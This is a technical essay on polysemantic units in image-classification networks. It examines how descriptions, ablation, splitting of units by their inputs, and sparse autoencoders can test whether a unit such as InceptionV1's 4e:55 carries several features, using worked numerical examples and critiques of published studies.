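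These results do little to settle what happened in InceptionV1. They come from different kinds of network, trained on text, and measuring how many neurons a model needs doesn't show whether a neuron's triggers are related. The same is true of arguments on Cammarata's side. Linsefors also doubts that neurons in language models are in superposition, but her reasons concern noise and compression in transformers, and would hold equally well if 4e:55 really did detect cats and cars. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports splitting some of that network's polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings, so two successful rereadings would not explain away every mixed unit in it.

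### Would "V shape" predict new images better?

A good description of a unit should predict its response to images that weren't used to write the description. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons this way by giving each one to another model, which judged whether the neuron would be active for a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages. Nobody seems to have published the same test for 4e:55, but it would be straightforward to compare how well "V shapes, and not round ones" and "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" predict its responses to new images.

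The result could depend heavily on how the test is set up. Suppose that 4e:55 is strongly active for 20 out of 1,000 photographs. Suppose also that 200 of the photographs contain a noticeable V shape, including all 20 that activate the unit, and that 30 contain a cat face, cat legs or a car front, including 14 of the 20. (These numbers are invented.) The two descriptions then compare like this:

| | "V shape" | "Cat or car" |
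|---|---|---|
| Active photographs it identifies | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Inactive photographs it wrongly includes | 180 | 16 |
| Accuracy when half the test photographs are active | 91% | 84% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 photographs | 82% | 98% |

The description "V shape" scores best if the test uses equal numbers of random photographs and photographs that activate the unit, but not if it uses the whole collection. V shapes are common in roofs, collars, branches and the corners of tables, so a description that covers them all will be wrong most of the time unless the unit responds to most of them.

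Carefully chosen images would be more informative than random ones, because they can include the cases on which the descriptions disagree:

| New image | "V shape" | "Cat or car" |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped jet of water | responds | silent |
| Open shirt collar | responds | silent |
| Cat with a very round face | weak or silent | responds |
| Car with a rounded front | weak or silent | responds |
| Plain black V on a white background | responds | silent |

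The plain V serves the same purpose as the artificial curves that Olah and colleagues used to test curve detectors. If the unit responds to it about as strongly as to a cat's face, the unit is a shape detector and the old description was wrong. If the unit barely responds, a V shape is at most one part of what is needed to activate it.

Researchers could also measure how much each property contributes. They would rate a few thousand new photographs for how V-shaped the main outline is ($v$), and record whether there is a cat ($c$) or the front of a car ($f$). Then they would fit the unit's input before the ReLU as

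$$z = \alpha v + \beta c + \gamma f + \text{constant}$$

If the unit detects only V shapes, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ should be close to zero, because a cat would add nothing beyond the shape of its face. If the 2020 description was right, $\alpha$ should be close to zero, and cats and cars should keep their effect whatever their outlines. All three could also be substantial, which would mean that the unit responds to V shapes and, separately, to cats and to cars. One might expect this from a shape detector that had also come to respond to the objects that most often contained that shape.

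## What ablation and the splitting of units show

Ablation tests directly whether anything later in the network depends on a unit's response. A description of the unit can't show this, even if it predicts the response to every new photograph. In an ablation, researchers remove the unit, or some of its inputs, and see which of the network's answers get worse. Checking the causal condition in Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic unit requires a test like this.

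### Three cuts to one unit

Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, r + v - 0.5)$ from a redness channel $r$ and a vertical-edge channel $v$, and later layers use it to recognise fire engines by their colour and picket fences by their edges. A jointly selective unit, with 1.5 in place of 0.5, might instead help them recognise red telephone boxes. Researchers would separately remove the whole unit, cut only its colour input, and cut only its edge input, measuring the network's accuracy on every class each time.

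| Cut | Classes that suffer, either-or unit | Classes that suffer, jointly selective unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole unit | Fire engines and fences | Telephone boxes |
| Colour input only | Fire engines | Telephone boxes |
| Edge input only | Fences | Telephone boxes |

The either-or unit still outputs 0.5 for a vertical edge when its colour input is removed. The jointly selective unit needs both inputs to reach its threshold, so removing either one stops it from activating.

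Cutting an input could also harm recognition of a class that nobody expected. Suppose a later unit recovers redness by computing $u - 0.5v$, where $u$ is the either-or unit's output. For a red object with a vertical edge, the later unit normally outputs 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If we cut the edge input to $u$, it outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and no longer detects the red object. The network would then be worse at recognizing fire engines, which would show that it had been subtracting the either-or unit's response to edges as interference, something a picture of what activates that unit could not reveal.

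In the first layer there is no separate colour input to cut, because the red, green and blue grids carry both the colour and the edges. The experimenter has to remove part of the weights instead. If $d$ is the pattern of weights that detects colour, scaled to length 1, the filter $w$ without it is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot d)\,d$$

For the added filter from earlier, this leaves exactly the edge weights, because its colour weights and edge weights are at right angles.

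The value that replaces the missing input also matters. If the redness channel is at 0.4 in an average photograph, setting it to zero lowers the either-or unit's response to a fairly clear edge (0.8) from 0.7 to 0.3. Cutting the colour input might then make the network worse at recognising fences, even though the edge input is intact. Holding the channel at its average avoids this.

Finally, other units may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a study of units that respond mainly to one class, warns that removing single units can be misleading because of this redundancy. A network with three redness units may still recognise fire engines well after losing one. This would be normal under superposition, which usually spreads each feature over several units. Researchers may therefore have to cut that feature's input to several units at once.

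Nobody appears to have published all three cuts for a unit that responds to colour and orientation. Several studies come close:

- Ukita (2018), whose work *Selectivity considered harmful* describes, found that removing units strongly selective for orientation lowers accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones.
- *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* removes either the most or the least colour-sensitive units in the first layer, then tests the network on colour and grey photographs. The choice of units mattered more in a network whose training imitated visual development than in an ordinary one.
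- *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* describes a version of AlexNet with two separate streams of layers. One stream came to handle colour and the other orientation. The colour stream contributed to recognising animate things, while the other contributed to both animate and inanimate ones.

All three deal with whole units or whole streams, so they can't separate two roles within one unit. The closest experiment to removing only part of a unit was done on language models. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) split a neuron's input weights into directions that each point strongly towards a small set of words, then removed one direction at a time with the formula above. The neuron's activity fell to nearly zero on passages matched to the removed direction and hardly changed on the others.

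Part of this result arises because Avrahamy and colleagues paired each passage with the direction it aligned with best, and removing that direction tends to have the largest effect there anyway. They also measured only the neuron's own activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's answers got worse on one subject but not on the others.

### Removing whole units

The first large ablation studies of image networks were about whether selective units matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set whole channels to zero. (They had also tried holding a channel at its average, which did more damage.) They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity,

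$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

This index is a poor measure of polysemanticity, because a unit that is equally active for two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and silent for the rest scores 0.998, almost the same as a unit that is active for only one.

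Removing a single unit can greatly lower accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

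With 365 classes, one is bound to do badly by chance, so the control matters. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, and this damaged the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. That is evidence against the simplest form of the turned-axes explanation, in which the units' axes are no more meaningful than any others.

Removing a unit can damage seemingly unrelated classes even when the unit responds to a single feature they share. One of the units that Zhou and colleagues removed mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The photographs that activate this unit show trade signs on a white background, and all three things carry lettering like that.

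The same study also bears on whether noise causes mixing. Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout on half the channels of the last convolutional layer. Compared with the network of the same width trained without dropout, removing any one unit did much less damage to single classes, and far fewer units matched a concept that people had labelled. We would expect both results if training with dropout spreads each feature over many units. However, accuracy also fell by about 2%, and a unit that matches no labelled concept may still have only one meaning.

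Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, another network trained to recognise scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units. They tested how well the network could tell a single class apart from all the others, with chance at 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

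| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. If each of 365 classes depends mainly on 20 of 512 units, then the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. The network therefore reuses its units heavily, but that doesn't make them polysemantic. A snow unit could help with ski resorts, glaciers and igloos and still detect only snow. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to many classes were the easiest to match with a single concept.

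If removing a whole unit damages many classes, or a strange mixture of classes, this shows that the network uses the unit, but not that the unit has several meanings. To test whether the network uses two separate responses of the unit, researchers have to remove one response and keep the other.

### A score for how polysemantic a unit is

Before cutting a unit's inputs, researchers need to find units worth cutting. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for this and apply it to ResNet-50, a widely used image network. For each unit, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most and convert them to lists of numbers with CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a common space. They sort the patches into two to five clusters and make three measurements:

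- $S$ is how much closer the patches are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.
- $Q$ is how well the clusters match the class labels of the photographs.
- $D$ is how clearly each cluster has a name, meaning how far the best-matching caption beats the second best.

Each measurement has a null baseline, a set of values that it would take if there were no real structure. For $Q$, they shuffle the patches' cluster labels, and for $D$ they shuffle the captions or take them from an unrelated subject. They then convert each measurement to

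$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{measured value} - \text{null average}}{\text{null standard deviation}}$$

The index is the product $\hat S \hat Q \hat D$. Each factor is 0.5 at chance, so a unit at chance on all three scores 0.125, and a high score requires all three to be high.

To create the baseline for $S$, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 lists of numbers together. This preserves every distance between patches, and $S$ depends only on those distances, so its value should hardly change, even though they describe the rotation as destroying the clusters. Yet $\hat S$ alone perfectly separated real units in the network's last stage from the baseline. This may be because the baseline values are almost identical, so their standard deviation is tiny and trivial differences produce a huge $z$.

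The index is also unstable. Rankings of the units based on their top 40 patches and their top 50 had a correlation of only about 0.42. When Gupta and Kumar calculated $D$ with a different version of CLIP's text model, its correlation with the original was about 0.21.

They found that scores rise with depth. The median unit in the fourth and last stage scored higher than three quarters of the units in the third. They attribute this to deeper layers packing complex concepts into fewer neurons, but the last stage of ResNet-50 has twice as many channels as the one before it. A simpler explanation is that deep units respond to things like dog faces and car wheels, which match class labels and captions better than textures do. $Q$ and $D$ would then rise with depth even if deep units were no more mixed than shallow ones.

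The intervention used ten high-scoring units and, for each, the patch of a photograph that activated it most. Replacing that patch with another from the same cluster raised the unit's activity by an average of 0.15 relative to its usual range, while replacing it with a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered the activity.

That fall is odd if either feature alone is enough to activate the unit strongly, since both clusters consist of patches that do so. The new patch may have clashed with the rest of the photograph, or the unit may need a feature together with its usual surroundings. In either case, the experiment changes the unit's input and records only its response, so it doesn't test whether later layers use either feature.

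### Splitting a unit by its inputs

A unit that responds to red and to edges should receive its signal from different channels for each. In the worked example, a red patch activates the unit entirely through $r$, and a grey edge activates it entirely through $v$. A jointly selective unit always needs both channels. Several methods use the difference in channels to divide one unit into parts.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) take the 100 photographs that activate a unit most. For each photograph, they estimate how much each channel in the layer below contributed by multiplying the channel's activity by how strongly a small change in that activity affects the unit. They then cluster the photographs with similar contributions and treat each cluster as a "virtual" unit. For example, one unit in a ResNet split into a virtual unit for lipstick and another for boars.

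Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the image patches within each part were. By this measure, sorting by contributions worked better than sorting by the layer's overall activity, which also reflects irrelevant things elsewhere in the photograph. But the number of parts is a setting, usually two, so the method will divide even a unit with a single meaning. The split also only sorts photographs, since the researchers didn't remove either pathway to see what the network lost.

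Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, went further and rewrote the network. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 and counted a channel as polysemantic if it met two criteria:

- For at least two classes, the channel provides more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class score in over 75% of that class's training images.
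- The average contributions from the layer below differ between the two classes, with a cosine similarity under 0.5.

They chose these thresholds by hand. They settled on 0.5 for similarity by checking that nearly all the pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a database of how words are related. Their main example is channel 1660, which matters for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, two classes with a similarity of 0.47.

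To split such a channel, they divide its incoming weights into those that matter mainly for the first class ($a$), those that matter mainly for the second ($b$) and the rest ($s$). Three new channels replace the old one, with weights $a + s$, $b + s$ and $s$. The network then adds the first two and subtracts the third:

$$(a + s) + (b + s) - s = a + b + s$$

This restores the original weights, so the network's answers stay exactly the same, provided that the ReLU comes after the sum.

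Averaged over every channel that met the criteria, the new channels had this much activity, relative to the original channel:

| Photographs of | First new channel | Second new channel | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| The second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

These averages are good, but Hesse and colleagues don't report how many channels split cleanly, so the method's success rate is unknown. The criteria for choosing channels also favour a good result, because the chosen channels' inputs already differ between the two classes.

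Both methods look only one layer back. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, traced the pathways back to the image in a version of AlexNet whose training pushed unneeded weights towards zero. One of its units responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They reasoned that if the two share some hidden property, it should be impossible to preserve the response to one without preserving the other.

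They scored every kernel, the slice of weights that a filter has for one input channel, by its influence on the unit's response to terriers. Then they deleted the kernels with the lowest scores, without retraining, until as few as 0.5% remained. They did the same for the cylinders. As the network shrank, the terrier version lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder version did the reverse. The two versions used largely the same kernels in the first layer but different ones after that.

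As a control, Hamblin and colleagues divided the images into two random halves, each with both terriers and cylinders. The two resulting networks behaved almost identically, which makes the earlier result more convincing.

*Subnetworks and Superposition*, a student project by Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan, separated a unit for dogs and stripes in a similar way and kept only 3–7% of the network. This is weaker evidence, because they searched for a network that responds to one group of images and not to anything else. Hamblin and colleagues tried only to preserve one response, so the loss of the other was a finding. A search that rewards separation may build a dog detector from the available parts even if the original unit didn't contain one.

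The most important result in the 2022 study concerns a unit with one meaning, a circle detector. Hamblin and colleagues showed it quarter-circle arcs at different angles and sizes, and extracted a separate network for each of two angles. Each network kept its response to arcs of any size at its own angle and lost the response to other angles. The two networks shared less than 10% of their kernels. So a circle detector can be split at least as cleanly as the unit for terriers and cylinders, even though the left and right sides of a circle are related.

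InceptionV1's boundary detectors should split in the same way, since changes of colour and texture reach them through different channels. So the triggers of a unit that splits cleanly may still share a property, if the network detects that property in several ways. A clean split does rule out a shared property that the network detects in only one way, and it rules out a unit that needs both triggers together.

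### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

The methods above take one unit at a time. A sparse autoencoder takes a whole layer and looks for a larger set of directions that explains its activity. It approximates the layer's activity $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction in a learned dictionary and $f_i$ is how active that item is. Training minimises the error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$, so that only a few items are active at once. If a layer holds many rare features in overlapping directions, the dictionary may recover them.

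In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained such autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the number of channels. The closest example to the colour-and-orientation unit in question is unit 44 in the second layer, which researchers surveying these layers in 2020 couldn't categorise. The autoencoder breaks it down into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast, and complex Gabor filters. This suggests a real early unit does mix colour with orientation, though Gorton didn't test it with plain colours and grey edges or cut any of its inputs.

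The known curve detectors in module 3b leave gaps, which are angles to which no single unit responds. Gorton found dictionary items that fill several of these gaps and confirmed this by measuring their responses to artificial curves. This is some of the best evidence that the layer represents features that have no unit of their own. However, these features are related, and the feature for a curve between two known angles could be a mixture of its neighbours.

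A "double curve" unit in the same module responds to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into three items, one for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty. In these, the third item shrank and the other two grew.

It is hard to draw much from this, because a larger penalty could remove a real shared feature too. Suppose that a layer has three channels, for V shapes, fur and shiny metal. A cat activates the first two and a car activates the first and third, all at strength 1:

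| Dictionary | Items active for a cat | Penalty for a cat | Penalty for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| V shape, fur, metal | V shape and fur | 2λ | 2λ |
| Furry V, metal V | Furry V | 1.41λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. (The direction for "furry V" has length 1, so it needs a strength of $\sqrt 2$.) The autoencoder would therefore split the V-shape channel into a cat part and a car part. That would appear to confirm the 2020 description of unit 4e:55, even if the unit detects only V shapes.

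The main objection to using sparse autoencoders as evidence of polysemanticity is that they can divide one broad meaning into false parts, which sound plausible because they correspond to things that really occur in photographs. Another unit in module 3b may be an example. It responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side, and Gorton's autoencoder splits it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector. The network could use these as two separate features, or "fur boundary" could just be a combination that occurs often enough for the autoencoder to add it to its dictionary.

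Hesse and colleagues cite other reasons for caution. Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and they can produce interpretable features even from language models with random weights.

The size of the dictionary is not evidence of a shortage either, because Gorton chose it before training. The dictionary for the second layer has 256 items, and the layer has 64 channels. To show that the layer holds more than 64 features, someone would have to show that later layers use more than 64 of the items in different ways.

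Gorton also found that no feature in module 3b lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, which complicates any count of channels. The autoencoder for that module originally covered only the branch's 96 channels, on the assumption that each feature stays in one branch. A later one covered the whole module. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some had almost none. Gorton thinks it likely that many features are spread across several branches, and those features could use as many as all 480 of the module's channels. These autoencoders cover the outputs of modules, so they don't show what happens in the narrow layers inside the branches, such as the 16-channel layer in module 3a.

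### What would connect a split to a shortage

Suppose all three cuts work as planned, and one unit does carry red for fire engines and edges for fences. This would show that two pathways meet in that unit and that the network uses both, but not why they meet. Incidental polysemanticity, in which two features happen to share a unit when training starts, would give the same result. *Selectivity considered harmful* similarly argues that removing selective units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn them.

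Further training could help distinguish the causes. In the split network of Hesse and colleagues, both new channels still feed into the old one, so they share its outgoing weights. Since the old channel contributes to both class scores, a cauliflower probably still raises the score for "digital clock" a little, and other channels must compensate. The split is designed to keep the network's outputs the same, so it doesn't test whether separating the outgoing weights would help.

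Researchers could give each new channel its own outgoing weights and continue training. They would compare the result with the original network after the same amount of extra training, and with a network given an extra copy of an ordinary channel.

| Result of further training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, mainly for clocks and cauliflowers, and the new channels stay separate | The network had too few channels and sharing this one was costly |
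| Accuracy rises for other classes, and a new channel acquires another meaning | The network had too few channels and had also left out useful features |
| Accuracy stays the same and the new channels stay separate | The features shared a channel by accident |

The second result is quite likely if channels are scarce. In the example of two features on one channel, each present 5% of the time, separating them reduces the average squared error by 0.005. Using the extra channel for an equally important feature that the layer had left out reduces it by 0.0475, almost ten times as much. Training would therefore tend to use new channels for omitted features first, and anyone who looked only at clocks and cauliflowers would wrongly conclude that channels had not been scarce.

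Separating features may also improve overall accuracy too little to notice, because features that rarely occur together do little harm by sharing a channel. Photographs that contain both features would make a more sensitive test. With a photograph of a cauliflower next to a digital clock, the experimenter could switch off only the new cauliflower channel and see whether the network gets better at recognising the clock. If it does, sharing had made the clock harder to recognise. Otherwise, the rest of the network was probably already correcting for the sharing.

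The three cuts would be most useful in networks of several widths. Harris and colleagues found that a very narrow layer has more units that respond to both colour and pattern, in networks trained on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10, but they didn't cut any inputs. If narrowness causes these mixed responses, the fire engines and the fences should depend on different units in a wider version of the same layer.
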